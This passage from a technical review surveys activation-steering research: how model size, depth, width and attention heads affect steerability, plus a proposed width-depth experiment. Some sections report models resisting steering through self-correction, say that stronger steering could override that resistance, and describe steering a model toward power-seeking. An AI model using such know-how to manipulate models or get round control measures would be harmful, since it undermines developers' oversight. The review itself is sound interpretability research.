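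Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, also got better results from a smaller model. They steered OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers. The four behaviours were toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source text. For each one, they computed steering vectors in four ways and tried ten strengths.

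Each set of responses received separate scores for how strongly it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three, which is low if any one of them is low. Out of 16 combinations of behaviour and method, the smaller model did significantly better in eight and the larger model in two. The smaller model also had a higher average score for the behaviour alone.

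Deshpande and colleagues added a vector at every layer, so a deeper model would receive more additions at the same strength setting. This could make the larger model's text less coherent even if each layer responded the same way. They caution that the result applies only to the OLMo models they tested.

### Studies that found larger models easier to steer

Billa found some evidence in the other direction while looking for a way to predict whether steering will work. He applied the model's output matrix to the activations at a given layer and measured how often the correct next word got the highest score in prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". He calls this measure linear accessibility, and calculating it requires no training.

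Comparing the output matrix with the small non-linear network that Billa trained on the same activations gives three cases:

- If neither method recovers the word, Billa concludes that the model does not yet represent the concept at that layer, so no steering method can work there.
- If only the non-linear network recovers the word, the concept is present but a difference-of-means vector will probably fail. Changing a sparse autoencoder feature might still work, though Billa did not test this.
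- If the output matrix recovers the word, a difference-of-means vector should work.

The reasoning is that the output scores depend roughly linearly on the residual stream, so adding a vector v to it changes the scores by about what the output matrix would give for v alone. If the matrix maps v to a high score for "France", adding v makes "France" more likely.

Billa tested this on 24 pairs of opposing answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models from Pythia 2.8B to Llama 3.1 8B. The rank correlation between a pair's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, the continent pair had an accessibility of 0.41, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.20. Both values were zero for the pair "ancient" and "modern".

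Pairs that score near zero on both measures account for part of this correlation. Among pairs with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stays at 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. One exception is the pair "even" and "odd", which had an accessibility of 0.27 in Gemma 2 2B but hardly responded to steering because the vector did not point towards the target word.

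The next table gives Billa's results for the Pythia models, with their layers and widths added. He could test 23 pairs on this family.

| Model | Layers | Width | Mean peak accessibility | Pairs above 0.1 | Mean rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.055 | 5 | 0.011 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.075 | 6 | 0.038 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.087 | 7 | 0.022 |
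| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.111 | 9 | 0.030 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.118 | 9 | 0.037 |

Billa calls a concept steerable if its accessibility is above 0.1. By this definition, the number of steerable concepts rose from five to nine as models grew, then levelled off. But this number is predicted from accessibility and doesn't measure how many interventions succeeded. The measured effect of steering was already as large at 410M parameters as at 6.9B.

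The steering effect fell between the 410M and 1B models, even though the 1B model is twice as wide. The 1B model has eight fewer layers, so depth may have helped more than width. The 2.8B and 6.9B models have the same depth, but the 6.9B model is 60% wider, and its accessibility was 6% higher and its steering effect 23% higher. Each comparison uses only one pair of models, and without repeated training runs we can't tell whether these differences are larger than chance alone would produce.

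Accessibility also depends on whether the model can answer the prompt correctly. On prompts that Gemma 2 2B could answer correctly, accessibility was between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the type of question. On prompts that it got wrong, accessibility was at most 0.17. Larger models can answer more prompts correctly, so higher accessibility may partly reflect that instead of easier control.

In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the larger of two Gemma 2 models appeared much easier to steer. The study used sparse autoencoder features related to refusal and looked for the smallest multiplier that changed the model's behaviour by a set amount. At layer 20, 12 of 100 features in the 2B model did not produce that much change at any multiplier tested, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9B model.

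However, layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model and only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Moving from layer 20 to layer 22 in the 2B model raised the share of unresponsive features from 12% to 27%, which is a larger change than the difference between the two models. Steering both models at the same relative depth might therefore have given a different result.

Steering a model's choice of software tool worked only slightly better in larger models. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that steering could switch the chosen tool in every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters, and less consistently in smaller ones. Among Qwen3 models, steering succeeded on 144 of 210 requests (69%) at 1.7B, 149 (71%) at 4B, 161 (77%) at 8B and 163 (78%) at 14B. The gap between 4B and 14B could easily be due to chance, because the uncertainty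 ranges were 50–90% and 57–95% after accounting for the particular choice of both tools and requests.

### Models that correct themselves while writing

A large model may also recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

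Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again and improved its score in 3.8% of its steered responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A separate language model split each response wherever the steered model restarted, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. These restarts are visible in the text, unlike self-repair between layers, which happens within a forward pass.

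McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Weaker steering alone therefore does not explain why the larger model corrected itself more often. They then ran three more tests on the 70B model.

To find parts of the model that contribute to self-correction, they first identified 26 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity did not lower it. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most self-correction still occurred without them.

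The next experiment tested whether the model has to detect the added vector to restart. In a fresh run without steering, the model continued from the copied beginning of an off-topic response. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched set of steered responses. Reading its own off-topic text was therefore enough to make the model restart, even without a vector to detect. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered ones did.

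The last test examined how the model stayed on topic after a correction. The researchers kept the steering on and scored the relevance of three kinds of continuation. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model.

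McKenzie and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. They also steered the models at different relative depths, adding the vector 41% of the way through the 70B model, with 47 layers remaining, and 59% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, with 13 remaining. They chose the 70B model's layer partly because it gave clearer examples of self-correction. Giving the smaller models the same off-topic text without steering would help show whether they resist steering less or are simply less likely to write "wait" after a mistake.

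Self-correction could interfere with both harmful and helpful steering, because the model cannot distinguish an attacker's vector from its developer's. If a developer steers a model towards honesty, it might drift back halfway through an answer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) raises the related hypothesis that when a model's weights are public, unauthorised people can steer it nearly as well as authorised ones. If so, stronger resistance to steering would hinder both groups about equally.

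A simple prompt can increase resistance to steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful self-correction rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Self-correction was most common in a narrow range of steering strengths, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. An attacker might therefore avoid resistance by steering more strongly, though this would make the text somewhat worse.

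The experiments used irrelevant and mostly concrete topics. McKenzie and colleagues note that models have difficulty recognising steering towards abstract concepts as abnormal, so models could resist vectors for refusal or honesty less strongly. The researchers have not tested this.

### Results across 36 models

Comparing a few models from one family can make a peculiarity of that family look like an effect of size. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

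DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised one truthfulness score from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B, a model from the family on which DoLa had been tested, but lowered the same score from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. The score changed little in most of the other models.

The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt, such as a list of words and their opposites that comes before a request for the opposite of a new word. The function vector method adds the average output of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. The task vector method replaces the residual stream at one layer with the stream from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues applied both to 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation.

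A method counted as nearly matching the examples if it reached at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors did so in 20% of model–task combinations with the standard settings, and in 52% after a search for the best settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters worked reasonably well with task vectors, which is some evidence that larger models are easier to steer. Results with function vectors showed almost no relationship to model size.

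Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts and hidden sizes, and found no discernible link between any of them and unreliable steering. This is weak evidence that shape doesn't matter, because the models also had different training data and training methods, which could hide an effect of width or depth.

### How dose and layer can create a trend

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that larger models can appear either easier or harder to steer than smaller ones, even within the same set of models. They steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris and measured whether words for Paris became more likely relative to words for a control concept, such as Tokyo. Their main comparison used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

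With the raw difference vector, a fixed multiplier and a fixed layer, the effect grew steadily with model size. But the relative strength of the steering differed between models, because the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size.

Wu and colleagues then set the dose as a share of the activation's length. They first added a vector as long as the activation, two-thirds of the way through each model. A concept passed their test if its vector favoured the target, the control's vector had the opposite effect, and random vectors did neither. The pass rates were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. This could suggest that larger models are harder to steer.

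Finally, they chose each model's layer and relative dose using some of the concepts, then tested those settings on the remaining concepts. The pass rates became 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Steering now worked best about 80% of the way through every model. The average effect, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The results are consistent with no trend, but they don't rule out a moderate improvement with size.

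The apparent growth in the original results depended on a combination of the raw dose, the layer and the way Wu and colleagues measured success. When they kept the improved measure and the larger set of concepts, even the raw dose at a fixed layer gave no significant trend.

Steering also had clear effects in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, 5.5 in the similarly sized Mistral Small 24B, and 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. These tests covered fewer layers and doses, so the exact values are less reliable, but the results suggest that model family can matter more than size.

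The table below compares the main studies.

| Study | Models | Task | Dose and layer | Measure | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Refusal | Average length of the differences; best single layer | Multiple-choice probability | Harder |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Four unwanted behaviours | Same range of multipliers; every layer | Behaviour, coherence and variety of text | Harder |
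| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Choosing between two words | Raw difference; one layer at a time | Accessibility and next-word probability | Easier by accessibility, then level |
| *Look Before You Steer* | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Refusal | Fixed set of multipliers; layer 20 | Share of features reaching a threshold | Easier |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2B to 70B | Irrelevant topics | Adjusted for each feature; one layer | Explicit self-correction | More resistant at 70B |
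| Da Silva and colleagues | Up to 36 models, 1.5B to 70B | Factual and word tasks | Searched for the best settings | Accuracy | No consistent pattern |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Mentioning a concept | Share of activation length; layer chosen separately | Relative word probability | No significant trend |

These results can all be correct because the studies measure different things. A small change at a late layer could make a larger model more likely to output "France", but the model could still return to the original topic over several paragraphs. A chat model could also be so cautious already that steering can make it only slightly more cautious, while a base model of the same size has no such limit.

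### Differences between behaviours in one model

How well steering works can depend as much on the chosen behaviour as on the model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at a single layer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the steered responses averaged 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie. Asking the model to do the same in a prompt gave 87.9 for traits and 89.1 for public figures. Adding a vector may shift a general tendency more easily than it supplies the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

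As steering strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more pronounced at first and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the target behaviour. A fixed steering strength could therefore be too low for one model and too high for another, even if both would respond equally well at their best strengths.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* offers one explanation for why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the distance between positive and negative examples divided by their spread. The relationship was similar in the smaller and larger models of each family.

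Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between separation and steering success. They measured the difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread, and scored free writing instead of multiple-choice answers. Either choice could explain the disagreement.

The *Signatures* experiments also included artificial activations with known feature directions. The separation ratio was high when the steering vector pointed close to the true feature direction, but it did not correlate with the largest overlap between features. Making a model wider might therefore reduce overlap without making a vector easier to find. The test did not measure side effects, which should depend more directly on overlap.

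### An experiment that would separate width from depth

To find out how shape affects steering, researchers would need to train a grid of models that vary width and depth separately. All the models should have the same training data in the same order, the same tokenizer and the same attention head size. The table gives one possible grid, with parameter counts from the formula N ≈ 12Ld².

| Width | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
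|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 million | 50 million | 101 million |
| 1,024 | 101 million | 201 million | 403 million |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 805 million | 1.6 billion |

Each row would show the effect of adding layers at a fixed width, and each column the effect of adding width at a fixed depth. The grid contains two pairs of models with equal parameter counts. For example, the 32-layer model with a width of 512 has as many parameters as the 8-layer model with a width of 1,024. Comparing them would show whether shape matters at a fixed size.

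Researchers have already trained grids of models that vary in width and depth, but for other purposes. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) gives results for 30 models, including seven with a width of 512 and between 2 and 32 layers. Two of the 30 are nearly the same size: one has 24 layers, a width of 512 and about 127 million parameters, and the other has 2 layers, a width of 1,024 and about 129 million. The paper reports the models' loss but not how they respond to steering, and no published steering study appears to have used such a grid.

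For each model and concept, researchers could add vectors of several lengths, measured as shares of the residual stream's length. They could then find the dose D that gives half of the largest effect, and fit

log D = a + b log d + c log L.

Here b gives the effect of width and c the effect of depth. A positive c would mean that deeper models need a larger relative dose, as the drowning-out idea predicts. Comparing Llama 2 7B with 13B would give only the sum b + c, because width and depth increase by the same proportion. Fort's comparison of two equally deep Pythia models avoids this problem, but it measured how much text an optimised vector can control, not how well ordinary steering works.

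The experiment would also need to test side effects. Researchers could measure how much steering at dose D changes predictions on unrelated text, and compare this with the change caused by random vectors of the same length. If extra width reduces side effects, these changes should shrink from the top of each column to the bottom. Also measuring the overlap between known concept vectors would help show whether reduced overlap is the reason.

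Steering at the halfway point leaves four layers to go in an 8-layer model but 16 in a 32-layer model. Researchers should therefore compare models twice, once at the same relative depth and again with the same number of layers remaining. They should also choose the best layer for each model using concepts separate from those in the comparison, as Wu and colleagues did.

The models would still differ in ability, since those with more parameters would usually have a lower loss. It would help to compare training checkpoints with equal loss and use only concepts that every model handles well. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. Researchers could test the smallest models on simple concepts such as sentiment, topic or language, but studying refusal would require larger models with identical safety training.

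## Attention heads as places to intervene

A developer can add a steering vector inside a single attention head instead of to the whole residual stream. A head's activations have far fewer dimensions, and some heads have recognisable functions, so an edit there might have fewer side effects. How well this works depends on whether different heads control different behaviours.

### What one head computes

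To work out how relevant earlier tokens are, a head computes two more short vectors for each token, a query q and a key k. Like the value vector, each has dₕ numbers. The score that token i gives to an earlier token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ.

A softmax turns these scores into weights, which the head uses to average the value vectors. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and the output matrix determine what information it passes on.

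Designers usually set the head size dₕ to d/H, where d is the width and H is the number of heads in the layer. The number of parameters then doesn't depend on the number of heads. For example, a layer with a width of 4,096 has as many parameters with 32 heads of size 128 as with 64 heads of size 64.

### The limit on attention scores

Smaller heads can produce fewer attention patterns. For a text of n tokens, the queries and keys form two n × dₕ tables, Q and K, where dₕ is the head size. The table of scores is QKᵀ/√dₕ, and its rank is at most dₕ, so every row is a combination of the same dₕ rows. With 1,000 tokens and a head size of 128, the table has a million entries but a rank of at most 128. Models that write text use only each token's scores with itself and earlier tokens, which loosens the limit somewhat.

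Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that an attention head with suitable query and key weights can produce any pattern of positive attention weights if the head size is at least n, the number of tokens, and the token vectors are linearly independent. If the head size is smaller than n, some patterns are impossible.

Even a tiny head can look up a single token. Suppose a head of size 2 spaces 1,000 keys around a circle. A long query vector pointing at one key gives that key the highest score, and the softmax can put nearly all the weight on it. But the head can't attend to two keys on opposite sides of the circle and ignore the ones between them. Opposite keys get opposite scores, so their scores can be equal only when both are zero, and then some of the keys between them score higher.

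Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared versions of BERT-large that differed only in how they divided their width of 1,024 among heads. Each version had 24 layers and 336 million parameters.

| Heads | Head size | Question answering (F1) | Sentence reasoning (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 90.9 | 85.0% |
| 16 | 64 | 90.6 | 84.5% |
| 32 | 32 | 90.5 | 84.4% |

This comparison isolates head layout from width and depth, and the effect on accuracy is small. Most of the training texts were 128 tokens long, so only the 8-head version had heads large enough to avoid the limit. In models of width 512, accuracy rose when the researchers added heads of a fixed size or enlarged the existing heads, but both changes also added parameters. The researchers did not measure how the models responded to steering.

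### Shared and compressed keys and values

A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. With 32 heads of size 128, it stores 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. Many recent models store fewer by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but have their own queries. If each set serves four heads, the model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer.

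Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector per token instead of keys and values. Each head uses its own matrices to compute keys and values from that vector. If the vector has 512 numbers, the model stores those plus a few more for the token's position.

Both designs keep the rank limit for a single head but restrict what the heads can do together. Four heads with keys of size 128 can compare tokens along up to 512 directions in total if their keys are separate, but only 128 if they share them. With a compressed vector of 512 numbers, all 32 heads in the layer draw on the same 512 directions, apart from the positional part.

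Sharing also leaves fewer places where a developer can edit one head alone. A change to a query or to a head's output still affects only that head, but a change to a shared key or value affects every head in the group, and a change to the compressed vector affects the whole layer. Head-level steering can still work in such models. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to choose heads in the original Llama 7B, which has separate keys and values, and in Qwen2.5 7B, which shares them. These models also differ in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sharing on control.

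### Features spread over several heads

Steering one head at a time works best if each head has one function. But a function might be spread over several heads, and each head may contribute to several functions, much as features overlap in the residual stream. Researchers call this attention superposition.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy example with five attention features, each with its own rule for where to attend and what information to move. A model trained to reproduce all five with only two heads mixed them in a geometric arrangement much like those in the toy models of feature superposition. This happened when each feature moved information along only a few directions, but tended not to when each used many. Such toy examples can mislead. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) mentions an earlier one that its creators later decided was not quite attention superposition.

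*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature in a language model that represents being inside a question starting with "Which". Three heads in one layer each contributed more than a tenth of the feature's variation. The study did not find this sharing across heads for a feature involved in induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text).

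Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in *Progress on Attention* by training a replacement for the attention in an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and more of its features linked tokens that had no apparent connection. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

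In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of small units that each write in only one direction. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in a layer. One unit helps predict "you" when the text repeats an earlier phrase, and two of the original heads contribute almost equally to that unit.

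About a quarter of the learned units drew on several of the original heads. Most did not, so many functions may still depend mainly on one head. The exact share probably depends on how the researchers trained the replacement, since a larger or smaller set of units would divide the same computation differently.

None of these studies varied the number or size of heads in a language model to see whether the sharing changed. In the toy example, five heads would make sharing unnecessary. But a real model might use extra heads to represent more features, as Elhage and colleagues' toy model did when they gave it more dimensions.

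Splitting the same width among more heads gives a layer more separate attention patterns but makes each head smaller. *Gated Attention Blocks* instead proposes changing how heads combine, using a design that prevents one kind of superposition, in which the outputs of different heads reinforce or cancel each other. The design has worked only in toy models so far.

### Choosing heads with a probe

A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, so a developer needs a way to choose among them. The standard method, Inference-Time Intervention, trains a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish examples that show a behaviour from those that do not. The developer then steers only the heads whose probes are most accurate on new examples.

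Some heads may score well by luck. If 1,024 probes each label 100 balanced examples at random, independently of one another, the best one will get about 66% right. Real heads aren't independent, but the developer should still test the chosen heads on examples that weren't used to select them.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that changing a head will change the behaviour. Zhan and colleagues ranked heads with a non-linear network that separates the behaviour-related part of each head's output from the rest. In Qwen2.5 7B, their top 48 heads barely overlapped with the 48 that linear probes selected. Across the models they tested, their method's truthfulness scores were on average 20% higher, in relative terms, than those of Inference-Time Intervention. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention for each head, so better selection may not explain the whole improvement.

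### Steering heads to reduce sycophancy

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared attention heads with other places to steer. They asked a model a factual question, replied to its answer with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and measured how often it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The table gives this rate for two models, with vectors from linear probes except where noted.

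| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vectors in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it. Steering with random vectors produced about a third of Llama's improvement, so the direction mattered too.

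Results on other questions were mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering heads reduced the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. In Llama, a simple instruction worked about as well, reducing the rate to 58.3%.

Probes could detect sycophancy even in places where steering hardly worked. A probe on Gemma's residual stream at layer 15 distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with 99.6% accuracy. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works better on attention heads because heads control how information moves between tokens. The heads with the most accurate probes paid more attention than other heads to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology.

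However, steering a head is a form of residual-stream steering. If a developer adds a vector u to the output of a head whose output matrix is W, the layer adds an extra Wu to the residual stream. Adding Wu directly at that point would have the same effect, so the advantage of heads must come from the directions, steering strengths or layers that the researchers chose.

Genadi and colleagues steered the residual stream one layer at a time, while their chosen heads could be in several layers. Steering more layers doesn't always help. In Llama, accuracy after the user's challenge was 36.0% with four feed-forward blocks steered and 41.5% with one. Researchers could test whether the directions explain the difference between head steering and residual-stream steering by comparing the two at the same layers, with vectors of the same length.

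### Building a steering vector from heads

The function vectors that Da Silva and colleagues tested are steering directions derived from attention heads. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built function vectors from prompts with ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt, with the same translations paired with the wrong words.

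To find the important heads, the researchers ran the model on shuffled prompts and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correct prompts. They kept the heads whose replacement most increased the probability of the right answer, then combined those heads' average outputs into one vector. They used three heads for Qwen2.5 7B and only one for Llama 3.1 8B. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a shuffled prompt to make Qwen put verbs in the past tense and Llama translate into Spanish.

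Shih and colleagues then asked whether the vector worked by recreating the model's own activation for the task. In this table, 100% is the improvement they got by copying in the last token's activations from a correct prompt, at the steering layer and every later layer.

| Change at the steering layer only | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from a correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
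| Add the function vector | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 1% | 2% |

The "natural size" is the length of the difference between the correct and shuffled activations at that layer. The function vector was 77 times that length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Both the model's own activation and a vector of realistic length had almost no effect at that layer. Steering produced the right answers without reproducing the model's own activation there.

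The difference in layers may partly explain this. The Qwen heads were in layers 16 to 18 and the Llama head was in layer 13, but the vectors worked best when added at layers 7 and 8. At those earlier layers, the models may not yet have gathered the task information at the last token. Shih and colleagues also caution that they tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

The vectors also differed in how specific they were to their tasks. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made results worse. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, at 67%. A developer who tested only the intended vector in Qwen could wrongly conclude that the model's heads had supplied a direction for the past tense.

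### How steering disturbs attention

A vector added to the residual stream also changes where heads look. Suppose a developer adds αv to every token, which changes each query by αa and each key by αb. Leaving out the division by √dₕ, the new score is

(qᵢ + αa) · (kⱼ + αb) = qᵢ · kⱼ + αa · kⱼ + αqᵢ · b + α²a · b.

The last two terms are the same for every token j that token i can attend to, so the softmax cancels them. The remaining term, αa · kⱼ, moves attention towards tokens whose keys point in the direction of a. This calculation ignores the rescaling before each layer and the rotations that many models use to mark token positions, either of which would stop the cancellation from being exact.

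A modest change in attention scores can substantially change where a head attends. Suppose one token has 80% of a head's attention, and steering lowers its score by 2 relative to all the others. Its odds were 4 to 1, and they fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which leaves it with about 35% of the attention.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this problem for vectors added directly to the queries. If the added vector is λr, the gap between the scores of tokens j and m changes by

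λr · (kⱼ − kₘ) / √dₕ.

Attention stays the same only if r is perpendicular to every such difference between keys. Making r nearly perpendicular to them protected the model's other abilities but removed most of the steering effect. Query steering works only by changing attention, so a developer can't prevent every change in attention and still steer the model this way.

They therefore tried to prevent only the harmful part. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), collects the differences between focus keys and tail keys on ordinary tasks and finds the few directions that account for 90% of their squared size. If the columns of U are those directions, the new steering vector is

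r′ = (I − UUᵀ)r,

which is r without its components along them. Steering can still move attention among the focus tokens or within the tail. SKOP applies this correction to the 20% of heads where r would disturb attention most, and uses the original vectors in the others.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model rated power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from 1 to 4. Accuracy figures for maths, science and instruction following are averages over several steering tasks.

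| Measure | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| School maths | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Following instructions | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |
| Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and avoided most of the damage. On one maths problem, ordinary query steering led the model to write, wrongly, that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza. With SKOP, the model solved the problem and still added power-seeking content.

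Luo and colleagues have not extended the method to residual-stream steering, which cut maths accuracy to 14.0% in the same comparison. They point out that a vector in the stream changes the queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks at once. The calculation above suggests a similar projection, with a in place of r, might protect attention, but it would not protect the feed-forward blocks. The projection would also have to suit every head that reads the stream, whereas SKOP can correct each head's vector separately.

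### Would more separable heads make a model easier to control?

If each head had one job, a developer could change that job without disturbing others. The replacement layers of He and colleagues come closest to this. Their units are interpretable, but the layers were fitted to existing models and don't make the original heads any more separate.

Separating the heads within a layer might also not be enough. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. This suggests that some attention features extend across layers.

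How far a model spreads a computation can also depend on the task. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model on two similar puzzles, in which the model had to track a hidden value while making a series of moves. When they edited the hidden value inside the model, the next step usually followed the edit. In one puzzle, blocking a single attention link in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, blocking any single link removed at most 24%, and blocking a set of four removed 69%. The head layout was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one computation was easier to isolate.

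Current evidence shows that heads can be useful places to steer existing models, but not that a different head layout would make a model easier to control. Researchers could test this by training language models with different numbers of heads, as in the 8-, 16- and 32-head versions of BERT-large, while keeping the width, depth, parameter count and training method the same. They could then measure how many heads share each feature and how much steering damages other abilities.

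## Bottlenecks and sparse connections built into the architecture

Some designs restrict how information moves through a model to make the model easier to read or edit. They may send predictions through a layer of named concepts, remove most of the connections between units, or allow only a few neurons to be active at a time. These restrictions usually reduce accuracy or require more computing power. Every ordinary language model already has a bottleneck at its output matrix, and the model's width determines how tight it is.

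### The output matrix

The output matrix W turns the final activation h into one score per vocabulary token, z = Wh. If each row of a table holds the scores for one text, the table's rank is at most d, the model's width. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such a model can't always match the true next-token probabilities, because their logarithms may need more than d dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

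The same limit applies to steering. Pythia 70M has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a change to its final activation can shift the 50,000 scores in only 512 independent ways. Adding a vector that raises one token's score will usually change many other scores too.

Narrow models may also lose accuracy because of this bottleneck. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse towards the end of training. The 160M model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 40.3% at its best checkpoint to 38% at its last. A single direction came to dominate the smallest models' output matrices around the time they got worse.

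To test the effect of rank, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices for them. Each new matrix was a product AB, where A had r columns and B had r rows, so its rank was at most r. Performance fell noticeably when r was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The layers and their width stayed fixed, so the experiment isolates the effect of the output matrix's rank. It doesn't prove that the bottleneck caused the decline late in training, and the 410M model declined even though its width of 1,024 is slightly above that threshold.

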